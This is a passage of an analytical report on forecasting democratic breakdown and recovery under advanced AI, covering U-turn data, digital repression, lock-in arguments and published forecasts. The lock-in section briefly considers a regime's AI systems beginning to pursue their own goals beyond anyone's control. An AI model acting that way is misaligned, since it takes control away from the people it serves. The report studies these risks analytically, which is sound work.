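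For a democracy with a starting risk of 0.3 percent a year, a q of 5 percent raises the 15-year risk from 4.4 to about 9 percent, even if both multipliers stay at 1. Including the same danger in a multiplier would count it twice. A 5 percent chance of seizure over 15 years equals about 0.34 percent a year, so a forecaster who also added that to the annual risk would get a total of about 14 percent.

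The seizure probability covers only attempts that would have failed, or never begun, without AI that replaced people who could have refused to help or gave a small group capabilities that nobody else had. If AI makes ordinary coups and self-coups more likely, the effect belongs in the leverage multiplier, L, when it comes from unemployment or citizens' weaker bargaining power, and in the information multiplier, I, when it comes from propaganda.

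## How to estimate whether a lost democracy would return

The last value to set is the recovery rate, r, which is the yearly probability that a lost democracy returns. In the long run, the number of democracies depends as much on r as on the annual risk of breakdown.

### Why long forecasts need a recovery rate

Suppose that every country is either a democracy or an autocracy. Each year a share h of the democracies break down and a share r of the autocracies become democratic. The share of countries that are democracies, D, stops changing when the two flows are equal:

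D × h = (1 − D) × r, so D = r / (r + h)

If h is 1 percent and r is 2 percent, D settles at 67 percent. If AI either multiplied h by four or divided r by four, D would eventually fall to 33 percent, because its long-run level depends only on the ratio of the two rates. But after 25 years, D would be about 40 percent if breakdowns had become more common, and still about 56 percent if recoveries had become rarer. A fall in the recovery rate could therefore do great damage before anyone was sure the rate had fallen.

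The same arithmetic applies to one country that starts as a democracy. With an annual risk of breakdown of 1 percent, the chance that it is not a democracy at the end of the period is:

| Yearly recovery rate | After 15 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 17% |
| 3% | 11% | 25% |
| 1% | 13% | 43% |
| 0% | 14% | 63% |

Even if lost democracies stopped returning altogether, the lowest figure would not quite double over a 15-year horizon, but it would be seven times as high over a 100-year horizon.

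The current numbers of democracies and autocracies give a crude estimate of r. There are almost as many democracies as autocracies, so if the numbers were stable, r would be about equal to h, or roughly 2 percent for an average country. But this estimate includes autocracies such as China and Saudi Arabia, which have no democracy to recover. Countries that have just lost their democracy regain it much more often.

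### How often countries have turned back

The best data come from research on "U-turns", in which a country becomes less democratic and then recovers. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, looked for U-turns in V-Dem's electoral democracy index. They counted a decline if it began with a fall of at least 0.01 in a year and added up to at least 0.10. They classed it as a U-turn if a rise of at least 0.10 began within five years after the decline ended. They accept that the five-year limit is arbitrary, but it gives most countries time for at least one election.

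Of the 204 declines that had ended by 2022, 98 (48 percent) became U-turns. Since the mid-1990s, the share was 70 percent (32 of 46). That figure is probably too high, because another 40 declines were still under way, and declines that reverse quickly are counted sooner than those that drag on. If none of those 40 reversed, the share would be 37 percent. At the end of 2025, the V-Dem Institute found ten countries in the recovery phase of a U-turn and 44 in decline.

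Many U-turns also don't involve regaining democracy. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, point out that 36 of the 68 U-turns that brought a country back to about its old score started and ended in autocracy. A forecaster needs only the cases that began as democracies.

V-Dem's *U-turns*, a January 2025 briefing by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg, covers those cases. Since 1994, democracy had broken down in 41 of the 49 declines with a known outcome. It had returned after 54 percent of breakdowns, usually soon. To turn that share into a yearly rate, the forecaster has to assume how long the returns took:

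1 − (1 − r)^T = 0.54

r is 7.5 percent if T is ten years and 14 percent if T is five years. Ten years is the safer assumption because, under the coding rules, a recovery can begin up to five years after the decline stops.

The rate at which lost democracies return almost certainly falls with time. Nord and Lindberg write that no democracy has regained its earlier level after a decline that lasted more than a decade, with the possible exception of Bolivia. They conclude that recovery then becomes close to impossible. That is too strong for a forecaster's purposes, because their list of U-turns leaves out returns after gaps of more than five years. Argentina's last military dictatorship took power in 1976 and ended in 1983, but the country's return to democracy is not on the list because the gap was six years. Chile returned to democracy in 1990, 17 years after its coup. Both count as recoveries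 for this purpose. A reasonable model would therefore use a high rate for the first few years after a breakdown and a lower but nonzero rate afterwards.

### Reversal before and after breakdown

In Poland in 2023 and Brazil in 2022, voters removed governments that had been weakening democracy. Nord and Lindberg's briefing lists both cases as averted breakdowns, so they are evidence about h, not r. The base rate already excludes declines that stopped short of breakdown, so a forecaster who also used Poland to raise the recovery rate would count it twice.

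Averted breakdowns are rare. A V-Dem briefing counted nine since 1900, eight of them in the last 30 years. They may also be temporary. The briefing named the United States as a recent example, but the country's democracy score then fell sharply in 2025.

Hungary is a test of whether a democracy can recover after breaking down. Its decline began in 2009, and V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy since 2018. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Viktor Orbán and won 138 of the 199 seats in parliament, according to WSOC-TV's *Following an election earthquake, Hungary ponders life after Orbán*. That is five more than a two-thirds majority, which Orbán had used to rewrite the constitution. If V-Dem classes Hungary as a democracy in its 2026 ratings, which are not out yet, the country will have recovered about 17 years after its decline began, well past the point at which Nord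 and Lindberg thought recovery was nearly impossible.

The two-thirds majority matters because Orbán had placed loyal officials in key institutions for years ahead. In April, an analyst at the think tank Political Capital doubted that the new government could do more than ask them to resign. By the end of November, the government had removed the president and forced out the head of the Constitutional Court, according to Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026). Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, judges the early record good overall and thinks the government has unusual power for an unusually large task. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, thinks undoing the damage is harder than winning the election was.

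Poland's new government did not have a majority as large as Hungary's. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the old ruling party, vetoed its court reforms, and the Constitutional Tribunal obstructed the government's attempt to free public broadcasting from party control. Hungary's large majority makes reform quicker, but it also lets the government remove judges and officials in ways a later leader could copy.

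Most recoveries have not lasted. Bianchi and colleagues examined countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994, and nearly 90 percent failed to maintain their regained level of democracy for five years. Only Mali and Malawi did, and both were undemocratic again in the sixth year. Officials from the old regime often block reforms, and new leaders use the powers they inherit. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit its powers, then dismissed his prime minister in 2018 and tried to replace him with the man he had defeated for the presidency. Zambia, long a standard example of democratic recovery, was an autocracy again by 2025.

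The five-year test is strict, because a country can slip below the level it regained and remain a democracy. But a recovered democracy is still at more risk than one that never failed. The forecaster can give recovered democracies a higher h, which requires a third state in the model, or simply lower r to allow for relapses. A rough adjustment would cut r from 7.5 to about 5 percent.

### Whether digital repression keeps autocrats in power

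These rates come from a period when most rulers had little or no AI. Two studies, one of China and one of dictatorships in general, give some idea of how AI might change the rates.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China. It combined data on 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and places that had bought more of it later had less unrest. The purchases also helped Chinese AI companies innovate, so repression and technology strengthened each other in what MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* describes as a connected cycle.

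This is fairly direct evidence that AI can suppress protest. It is weaker evidence that AI helps a regime survive, since the Communist Party was secure before it had facial recognition, and a study of one country can't compare regimes that fell with regimes that didn't. The incidents also come from a database built on news reports, so if local officials tightened censorship when they bought cameras, part of the apparent drop in unrest may be a drop in reporting.

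In *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright compared dictatorships around the world from 2001 to 2017. They built an index from expert ratings of six practices, including monitoring social media, filtering the internet and shutting it down. A one-unit increase in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of an anti-government protest in a given year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58 percent. Rulers who increased digital repression also used more torture and political killing, perhaps because surveillance helped them identify targets.

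The evidence that digital repression helps dictatorships survive depends on how they are compared. In an average year, 3.7 percent of the dictatorships collapsed. When Frantz and colleagues compared regimes with each other, those with one more unit of digital repression had a risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, a reduction of roughly a third, but this difference was not statistically significant with two other standard methods. Within the same regimes over time, the effect was close to zero and not significant.

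Both results are doubtful. Regimes that were already secure may have had more money and time for digital controls. North Korea had the highest score on the index, and hardly anyone thinks internet filtering keeps the Kim family in power. But the comparison over time rests on only 41 collapses in 17 years, too few to detect a moderate effect. The effect could therefore plausibly be anything from zero to a reduction of about a third. The data also end in 2017, and most of the six practices don't need AI, so much better surveillance could have a larger effect than anything in the sample.

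Another problem is that many dictatorships that collapse give way to another dictatorship rather than to democracy. We can apply the reduction of a third to r only if we assume that digital repression prevents collapses and returns to democracy in equal proportion.

### What carries over to a democracy that has just broken down

A new autocracy usually has opposition parties, some independent judges and journalists, and elections that the government could lose. V-Dem links U-turns to these things, along with mass protest, broad coalitions and foreign support. The findings on protest carry over best, because organisers in a new autocracy are at least as easy to watch as those in an old one. The findings carry over less well to voting, because a camera can identify people at a demonstration but can't show how they mark a secret ballot. Hungarians voted Orbán out after 16 years in which his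 party had gained great influence over the media.

AI could do the most damage by shortening the time a new ruler needs to become secure. East Germany had about one spy for every 66 citizens, and a force of that size takes years to recruit and train. Frantz and colleagues note that a government can now buy surveillance systems abroad and teach a small group of officials to use them. In their data, democracies had almost as much capacity for digital repression as dictatorships but used it far less, so a leader who ended democracy would inherit that capacity immediately and may not need to buy much. U-turns have typically come within about five years of the start of the decline, so a ruler able to suppress opposition from the beginning could prevent recovery in the years when it has usually happened.

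There is no direct test of whether advanced surveillance affects a lost democracy's chance of returning. Such a test would have to compare recent breakdowns in which rulers had advanced surveillance with ones in which they did not, and the rulers who bought it would probably differ from the rest in other ways too.

### The argument for lock-in

Some writers expect AI to cause lock-in, in which a regime becomes so hard to remove that the recovery rate, r, is close to zero.

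The economist Bryan Caplan made an early estimate in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He thought that past totalitarian regimes had softened or ended largely because their leaders died and the successors lost faith in the system, as happened after Stalin and Mao. Better surveillance would help a regime control its citizens, and life-extending medicine could solve the problem of succession by keeping its leaders alive. Freer countries abroad also weakened these regimes by giving people something to compare their own government with. Caplan lowered his estimate to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if only one remained.

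Caplan admitted that these were guesses. They concern the whole world over a thousand years, so they can't be converted into a recovery rate for one country by 2041. The 250-fold gap between his two conditional figures is still useful because it shows how heavily his estimate depended on rival states.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove the internal causes of a regime's decay. Human institutions drift because people die, forget, change their minds and disagree about what the founders meant. A regime could store its goals digitally, keep many copies, and correct errors by comparing them. AI systems that reliably pursued those goals could run the government and the police, and consult the stored originals when new questions came up. If no stronger rival interfered, such a regime might last for millions of years. This claim is about technical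 possibility, and it assumes that developers will have learned to make AI follow its instructions faithfully. It does not give the probability that anyone would build such a regime.

Splits within the elite can prevent lock-in. Coups removed about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only about 9 percent of those that fell from 2001 to 2017, according to Frantz and colleagues. Protests removed 23 percent in the later period, and elections about as many. If AI let a ruler watch every general and minister, it would therefore block a way out of dictatorship that has already become less important. The larger danger is to protests, because machines could put them down without relying on soldiers who might refuse to shoot, though the few people who controlled the machines could still fall out with one another.

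Succession matters less for a forecast that ends in 2041, since a leader who takes power in his fifties will probably still be alive then. It also hardly matters whether lock-in is permanent, because a regime that would last 20 years would outlast the 15-year forecast period, as would one that would last a million.

Foreign pressure has a mixed record. Many of the U-turns of the 1940s happened because Allied armies liberated countries occupied by Germany and its partners. During the Cold War, foreign patrons helped dictators survive, which Nord and colleagues suggest is one reason fewer declines were reversed in those decades. A small autocracy that rented its AI from foreign companies could lose access to it overnight. The United States would be much harder to pressure, because it has several of the leading AI companies and the strongest armed forces.

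Technical failure is probably the most underrated obstacle to a ruler keeping power in the short run. A ruler who seized power in the 2030s would depend on early AI systems that had never run a country, and opponents might break into them. But democracy would not necessarily return if the regime's AI failed. If the systems began to pursue their own goals, neither the ruler nor the citizens would be in control.

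These obstacles make permanent lock-in unlikely in any one country by 2041, but over centuries even rare cases would accumulate. If h is 1 percent, one breakdown in ten is permanent, and r is 2 percent after the others, the share of countries that are democratic or could become so again would halve about every thousand years. D would eventually fall to zero, whereas it would settle at 67 percent if no breakdown were permanent.

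### A range for the recovery rate

The recovery rate should depend on both how democracy was lost and how capable AI is. A leader who took ten years to weaken the courts and the press still needs other people's cooperation, but someone who used AI to seize power may not need it.

| Situation | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid progress, democracy lost through erosion or an ordinary coup | 1% | 3% | 8% |
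| Rapid progress, democracy lost through an AI-enabled seizure | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

These values are judgments. The central value for slow progress starts from the 7.5 percent in the U-turn data and is reduced to allow for relapses. The 3 percent for erosion under rapid progress is lower by roughly another third, based on the larger of the two effects that Frantz and colleagues found for digital repression. Future surveillance should be much better than anything in use by 2017, which is the reason for making so large a reduction despite the weak finding. The high value of 8 percent allows for the possibility that AI helps the opposition to organise as much as it helps the ruler to monitor them.

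No direct data exist on whether democracy returns after an AI-enabled seizure of power. A central estimate of 1 percent per year gives about a 10 percent chance of return within ten years, mostly through foreign pressure, technical failure or a quarrel among the people in control.

If a third of breakdowns under rapid progress were seizures of this kind, the average annual recovery rate would be about 2.3 percent. For a democracy with a 1 percent annual risk of breakdown, lowering the recovery rate from 5 to 2.3 percent raises the chance that the country is not a democracy from 10 to 12 percent after 15 years, and from 17 to 29 percent after 100 years.

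## How to combine the parts and compare the result with published forecasts

A forecast of a first breakdown within 15 years needs every input except the recovery rate: the base rate, the scenario weights, the two multipliers and the seizure probability.

### One calculation in full

The inputs in this table are all illustrative and describe a rich, long-established democracy that is not in decline. The combined multiplier is the leverage multiplier times the information multiplier. The values of 1.5 and 4 are set high to make the effect of AI easier to see. The central values from the earlier sections multiply to about 1.2 under slow progress and 2.4 under rapid progress.

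| Illustrative input | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the scenario | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Annual risk without advanced AI | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Combined multiplier | 1.5 | 4 |
| Seizure probability over 15 years | 0% | 5% |

Without advanced AI, the chance of surviving 15 years is 0.997^15, or 95.6 percent, so the risk of breakdown is 4.4 percent.

Under slow progress, the annual risk is 0.3 percent × 1.5, or 0.45 percent. The chance of survival over 15 years is 0.9955^15, or 93.5 percent, so the risk over that period is 6.5 percent.

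Under rapid progress, the annual risk from slow pressures is 0.3 percent × 4, or 1.2 percent, so the chance that democracy survives them for 15 years is 0.988^15, or 83.4 percent. The country also has a 95 percent chance of avoiding a seizure of power. Multiplying the two gives a 79.3 percent chance that democracy survives, so the risk of losing it is 20.7 percent.

The overall risk weights the two scenarios:

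0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 20.7 = 12.2 percent

AI therefore adds 7.8 percentage points to the original 4.4. The slow pressures under rapid progress account for nearly five of those points, seizure for less than two, and slow progress for the rest.

With the central values from the earlier sections, the overall risk is about 9 percent. This calculation gives rapid progress a weight of 45 percent, applies the multipliers for that scenario only from 2032, and assumes a 1 percent chance of seizure in the slower scenario. For the United States, with a starting risk of 1.1 percent a year and the other inputs unchanged, the result is about 24 percent.

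### Changing one input at a time

A forecaster can find out which inputs matter by changing them one at a time. The ranges here come from the earlier sections. For the multipliers, the lowest value combines both low estimates and the highest combines both high ones.

| Input changed | Values tried | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk without advanced AI | 0.1% to 1% | 5.6% to 31.6% |
| Multiplier under rapid progress | 0.56 to 10 | 6.9% to 19.9% |
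| Seizure probability under rapid progress | 1% to 20% | 10.9% to 17.2% |
| Weight of rapid progress | 0.2 to 0.6 | 9.4% to 15.1% |
| Multiplier under slow progress | 0.81 to 1.95 | 10.4% to 13.3% |

The annual risk without AI affects the overall risk most, because the multipliers apply to it in every year of both scenarios. Raising the seizure probability from 5 to 15 percent raises the overall risk to just 15.6 percent, because that probability applies only in the 40 percent of futures with rapid progress.

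The ranking changes if the starting risk is very low. If it is 1 in 3,000 per year, the upper limit of Treisman's estimate for the United States in 2016, the overall risk falls to 3.2 percent, and about 60 percent of that comes from seizure. The multipliers add little because they multiply a small number, whereas the seizure probability doesn't depend on the starting risk. Varying the seizure probability from 1 to 20 percent then moves the overall risk from 1.6 to 9.1 percent, while varying the rapid multiplier across its full range moves it only from 2.6 to 4.3 percent.

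### Which input deserves more research

The input with the largest effect may not be the best one to study. Halving the upper limit on the annual risk for rich, old democracies from 0.2 to 0.1 percent would take another 1,500 country-years without a failure, or 30 years if there are 50 such countries.

For anyone who accepts a starting risk near 0.3 percent, the rapid multiplier deserves the most research, because it has the second-largest effect and researchers could narrow its range with existing data on oil-producing democracies. For someone who trusts the regressions' much lower figures, seizure deserves more research, because it would make up most of their forecast.

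### Reporting a range

Setting every input to its lowest value gives an overall risk of 1.3 percent, and setting every input to its highest gives 60 percent. That range is too wide to be useful, since reaching either end would require all five inputs to be at the same extreme.

A better method is simulation. The forecaster draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the risk, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the middle 80 percent of the results. A rough shortcut is to divide each result in the table above by 12.2 and take the logarithm. The forecaster then squares the logarithms for the low results, adds them, and takes the square root to get the combined distance downwards. The same steps with the high results give the distance upwards. The resulting range, about 4 to 38 percent, assumes that errors in the inputs are independent. If a forecaster who underestimates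 the speed of AI also tends to underestimate its effects, the range should be wider.

Scoring still requires one number, and the result from the central inputs is usually too low. Suppose the forecaster thinks annual risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 percent are equally likely, and these give results of 5.6, 12.2 and 31.6 percent. The forecaster should state the average, 16 percent, rather than the central result of 12.2 percent, because the high values raise the risk by more than the low values reduce it. The forecaster should also publish separate figures for slow and rapid AI progress, so that readers who disagree about AI can apply their own weights.

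### What the expert panel forecast

The most relevant published forecast comes from the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. That wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists, so they probably know more about AI than about how democracies fail.

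The survey asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the EIU index would class as "authoritarian" by 2040. China and Russia are the two in that class now. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. When the question set no condition about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the count to stay at about two.

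Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that the total would reach four or more, which the Institute interprets as two of the eight democracies becoming authoritarian. The median expert put the chance of five or more at 5 percent. Panelists who expected higher totals argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought it would widen the range of political outcomes, mostly by adding less democratic ones.

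The two forecasts are compatible. Suppose rapid progress has a 40 percent chance, and each democracy has a 1 percent chance of becoming authoritarian under slow progress. The most likely total is still two, even if rapid progress brings a one in four chance of four or more.

### From eight countries to one

To compare the survey with a forecast for one country, we have to work backwards from the group. If each of the eight democracies has the same probability p of becoming authoritarian, and their fates are independent, then:

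P(two or more) = 1 − (1 − p)^8 − 8p(1 − p)^7

The subtracted terms are the chances that none falls and that exactly one falls. The result is 25 percent when p is about 12 percent. Spread evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2040, a 12 percent risk is about 0.9 percent a year.

This is high for such a demanding event. According to EIU, only Angola became authoritarian in 2025, out of roughly 107 countries that weren't already. That is also about 0.9 percent, but the 107 included more than 30 hybrid regimes, which were much closer to the authoritarian threshold than the United States or India. One year is a small sample, but the median expert's answer implies that under rapid progress, eight large democracies would fall to the lowest class at about the same rate as all the world's non-authoritarian countries did in 2025.

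### How much the countries would fall together

If each of the eight democracies had an independent 12 percent chance of falling, the chance of three or more falling would be about 6 percent. The median expert gave 5 percent, so the survey suggests hardly any clustering between countries.

A common cause would give a different pattern. Suppose that in one third of rapid-progress futures, something goes wrong that gives each of the eight a 30 percent chance of becoming authoritarian, and that in the other two thirds each has a 1 percent chance. The probability of two or more is still 25 percent, but the other probabilities change:

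| | At least one falls | Two or more | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 12% each | 64% | 25% | 6% |
| Common cause | 37% | 25% | 15% |

Clustering matters even more for larger groups. *Will the majority of Western democracies cease to be de facto democratic*, a play-money prediction market, covers 30 countries and resolves using the EIU index. After the first of its eleven years, none of the 30 had stopped being democratic, and Croatia was closest to doing so, with a score of 6.50. If each country had an independent 12 percent chance of ceasing to be democratic, the probability that at least 16 would do so would be about 1 in 20 million. With the common cause from the example, it would be about 1 in 470, so a forecast for this market depends almost entirely on how much clustering the forecaster assumes.

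Democracies sometimes fall in clusters, as many did in the 1930s and in 1940. Political scientists call the present decline a "third wave of autocratisation" (Rudolphina, *The third wave of autocratisation*). Democracy Without Borders reports that V-Dem's researchers newly identified ten countries as declining in 2025, including three of the eight: Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. These declines are much less severe than a fall to authoritarian rule, and a shared change in the experts' standards could explain part of the pattern. But many of the eight countries would also get their advanced AI from the same companies. Given a 25 percent chance that two or more fall, a 10 to 15 percent chance that three or more fall seems more reasonable than 5 percent.

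### What the medians can hide

The experts may expect breakdowns to cluster even if their survey answers don't show it. The calculation above gave all eight countries the same risk, but the experts probably consider some less secure than others. If breakdowns are independent, with a 34 percent chance in each of two countries and a 5 percent chance in each of the other six, the probability of two or more is still 25 percent, but the probability of three or more falls to about 5 percent. Clustering raises the chance of a third breakdown, so it could cancel out the effect of unequal risks.

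Medians for different questions can also be inconsistent with each other, since the expert with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to another. Suppose three experts all treat the eight countries as independent, but the first gives each country a 4 percent chance of falling, the second 12 percent and the third 25 percent. Their median probability is 25 percent that two or more countries fall and 6 percent that three or more do. The averages are 31 and 13 percent. Someone who trusted the three experts equally should use the averages, and would then expect clustering that none of the three predicted, because if the most pessimistic expert is right, all eight countries are in more danger at once. Experts on the panel disagree widely, so this effect could be large.

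The round figures of 25 and 5 percent suggest that panelists gave percentiles of the count, although they may just have chosen round numbers. If they did give percentiles, these probabilities are lower limits. An expert whose 75th percentile is four countries thinks four or more is at least 25 percent likely, and possibly much more likely.

The list of the ten largest economies could also change by 2040, which could alter the count even if no country became more or less democratic. The count would rise if an authoritarian country replaced Canada or Italy, and fall if a democracy replaced Russia.

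The survey can't supply a risk multiplier either. The Institute compares a forecast that assumes rapid progress with an unconditional forecast, which already includes the futures where progress is rapid. The ratio between them would therefore understate the difference between rapid and slow progress.

### What Metaculus's 13 percent measures

The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (will_aldred, 2024) seems to address the subject directly. In November 2025, the estimate from 36 forecasters on the online forecasting platform was 13 percent. It is unclear from the title what this is a percentage of, and a reader could easily take it for the probability that democracy survives.

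The estimate for will_aldred's question, which ranges from 8.2 to 25.3 percent, is most likely for the share of the world's population living in liberal democracies. It is almost certainly not a probability, because Metaculus gives a range when forecasters are predicting a quantity and a single "chance" for yes-or-no questions. Our World in Data, a site that publishes long-run statistics, counted about a billion people in liberal democracies in 2023 and another 1.3 billion in electoral democracies. In a world of about 8 billion people, that was about 13 percent in liberal democracies and almost 29 percent in either kind.

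This reading is an inference, so anyone using the figure should first check the question's resolution criteria. If 13 percent refers to liberal democracies, the forecasters expected AGI to leave the share about where it was in 2023, but if it refers to all democracies, they expected the share to fall by half.

Another forecast supports the reading that little would change. In Metaculus' *How many people will be living in liberal democracies in the world*, which is not conditional on AGI, the median for 2032 was about 1.17 billion, again roughly 13 percent of the expected population. The forecasters were very unsure about later years, and for the most distant one, the middle half of the forecast ran from 123 million people to 4 billion.

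Since November 2025, V-Dem's researchers have stopped classing the United States as a liberal democracy. This removes about 340 million people and lowers the current share to around 9 percent if nothing else changed, so 13 percent would now be an improvement. The forecast had been fairly steady until November. When the question had 31 forecasters, Metaculus showed a median of 13.5 percent and an upper quartile of 33.7 percent. The main change by November was that forecasters considered very high shares less likely.

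The question's date depends on when AGI arrives. On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a middle range from March 2028 to October 2036. Adding five years gives late 2035, with a range from 2033 to 2041.

The question also leaves out some of the worst futures, because its series, Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), assumes that AGI has not caused human extinction. Metaculus forecasters would consider this a small omission, since they give only a 1 percent chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. But the forum post *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, by someone who then worked there, puts the probability of "doom" at around 60 percent. A reader who agreed would regard the 13 percent as a forecast about fewer than half of all futures.

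The same post recommends relying on Metaculus's combined forecast for short-term geopolitical questions, but examining forecasters' reasoning before giving much weight to a long-term forecast. The democracy question had no comments in November 2025, so there was no reasoning to examine, and the 13 percent forecast deserves little weight even if this report interprets it correctly.

### Forecasts for the United States

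Several forecasts cover only the United States and are not conditional on AI. The median Metaculus forecast for the country's EIU score in 2040 was 7.08, with a middle range from 6.26 to 7.68, according to figures published alongside Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021). If the lower half of the forecast follows a bell curve, the chance of a score of 6.0 or below is about 19 percent, and the chance of 4.0 or below is about 0.6 percent. The second figure depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve because it is so far out in the tail.

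Metaculus' *Will the US continuously be a Liberal Democracy* uses a much stricter standard for survival. In January 2025, its forecasters gave the US an 82 percent chance of remaining a liberal democracy without a break until 2030, and a 73 percent chance until 2040.

Bright Line Watch regularly surveys political scientists. In its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), 568 political scientists who answered in July divided 100 percent between four descriptions of the American system in 2032. On average, they gave 24 percent to free and fair elections with strong checks on power, 41 percent to free and fair elections with moderate checks, 27 percent to unfair elections with weak checks, and 8 percent to a system whose leaders can't be voted out.

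The last two add up to 35 percent, but 42 percent of the political scientists chose one of those two descriptions when asked about the present. Unlike V-Dem's researchers, many of them think American democracy has already broken down, so the 35 percent is not a forecast of a future breakdown. The answers also depended heavily on the next presidential election. On a scale from 0 to 100, the political scientists rated American democracy at 60 in July. They expected it to be at 49 in 2032 if a Republican endorsed by Trump wins in 2028, and at 72 if a Democrat wins. A forecast that considered AI but ignored this election could miss a larger short-term influence on the United States than AI.

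### Why the forecasts differ

| Forecast | What counts as failure | When | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | V-Dem classes the country as an autocracy | Any time in 15 years | None | 12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, per country | EIU score of 4.0 or below | 2040 | Rapid progress | About 12% |
| Metaculus, United States | EIU score of 4.0 or below | 2040 | None | Under 1% |
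| Metaculus, United States | No longer a liberal democracy | Any time to 2040 | None | 27% |
| Bright Line Watch, United States | Unfair elections and weak checks, or worse | 2032 | None | 35% |
| Davidson, United States | AI-enabled coup | No period given | None | 10% |
| Garfinkel, world | Substantially smaller share of people in democracies | In 1,000 years | People still exist and make some key decisions | About 80% |

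Differing definitions account for much of the spread between forecasts. In the Metaculus forecast of the American EIU score, lowering the threshold from 6.0 to 4.0 cuts the probability by a factor of about 30. The forecast period explains Garfinkel's high figure, but it doesn't explain why Bright Line Watch's forecast for 2032 is higher than the worked example's forecast for 15 years, since a shorter period should give a lower probability. That difference comes mainly from disagreement about whether American democracy has already failed, and partly from the United States starting at a higher risk than the country in the example.

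Conditioning on rapid progress has a smaller effect. In the worked example, the risk is 20.7 percent under rapid progress and 12.2 percent overall, so comparing a conditional forecast with an unconditional one would cause an error of less than a factor of two.

The worked example and the survey both give 12 percent only by coincidence, because they describe different events. To compare them, the forecaster has to convert the 20.7 percent risk of breakdown under rapid progress into a risk of falling to 4.0 on the EIU index. An eroded democracy may not fall that far. V-Dem classes Hungary, India and Georgia as autocracies, but all three scored above 4.0 on the EIU index for 2025. If every AI-enabled seizure of power and a quarter of the cases of erosion led to a score of 4.0 by 2040, the risk would be about 9 percent. If half of the cases of erosion did, it would be about 13 percent. The survey's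 12 percent lies between these figures, so the median expert's view is close to the worked example once both describe the same event.

The Metaculus forecast for the American EIU score is harder to reconcile with the survey. If rapid progress has a 40 percent chance and no democracy would become authoritarian under slow progress, the survey's 12 percent becomes 4.8 percent overall, about eight times the Metaculus figure for the same index and year. Part of the gap may come from using a bell curve to estimate the tail. But the survey's experts were asked to imagine rapid AI progress, while the Metaculus question did not mention AI, so its forecasters may not have considered the futures where the risk is highest.

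## How to check the method against past forecasts of democracy

Fifteen-year forecasts about advanced AI and democracy can't be scored yet, but researchers have scored shorter and simpler forecasts. On the whole, political scientists have expected too much to go wrong, while AI forecasters have expected too little progress. A forecast about AI and democracy can contain both errors, which bias it in opposite directions.

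### Scoring forecasts of rare events

For several forecasts, the Brier score is the average of the squared differences. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two countries a 30 percent chance of breakdown, and only the first breaks down:

First country: (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49

Second country: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The average is 0.29. Saying 50 percent both times would have given 0.25, the usual benchmark for someone who knows nothing about the question.

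That benchmark is much too easy when events are rare. If 4 out of 100 democracies break down, a forecaster who says "no" every time scores 0.04, which looks excellent even though they missed every breakdown. Giving every country a 4 percent chance scores 0.038. A forecaster who gives 40 percent to ten countries, including the four that fail, and zero to the rest scores 0.024. The fair comparison is with the base rate:

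skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / score from always giving the base rate)

The third forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.024 / 0.038, or about 37 percent. The forecaster who always says "no" has a skill slightly below zero.

The Brier score also adds little penalty for extreme confidence. If a democracy breaks down, someone who gave it a 0.3 percent chance of doing so scores 0.99, and someone who gave it one in a billion scores 1.00. Under the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, they score 5.8 and 20.7, and someone who gave it zero chance gets an infinitely bad score. The logarithmic score is therefore the better test of very low estimates such as Przeworski's.

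### Models that look two years ahead

*Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) introduced a model that forecasts "adverse regime transitions" in 169 countries. A transition is a fall of at least one class on V-Dem's four-class scale, such as the recent American fall from liberal to electoral democracy, or an electoral autocracy becoming a closed one. The paper puts a country's chance of a transition over any two years at roughly 4 percent, so a forecaster who always said "no" would be right about 96 percent of the time.

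V-Dem's *V-Forecast* describes a model that averages three machine-learning methods, which draw on more than 400 variables. The researchers trained the methods on data from 1970 to 2009, used the 2010 data to forecast 2011 and 2012, then added a year and repeated the process. Each forecast used only information from before the period it covered, which is a much harder test than fitting a curve to known outcomes.

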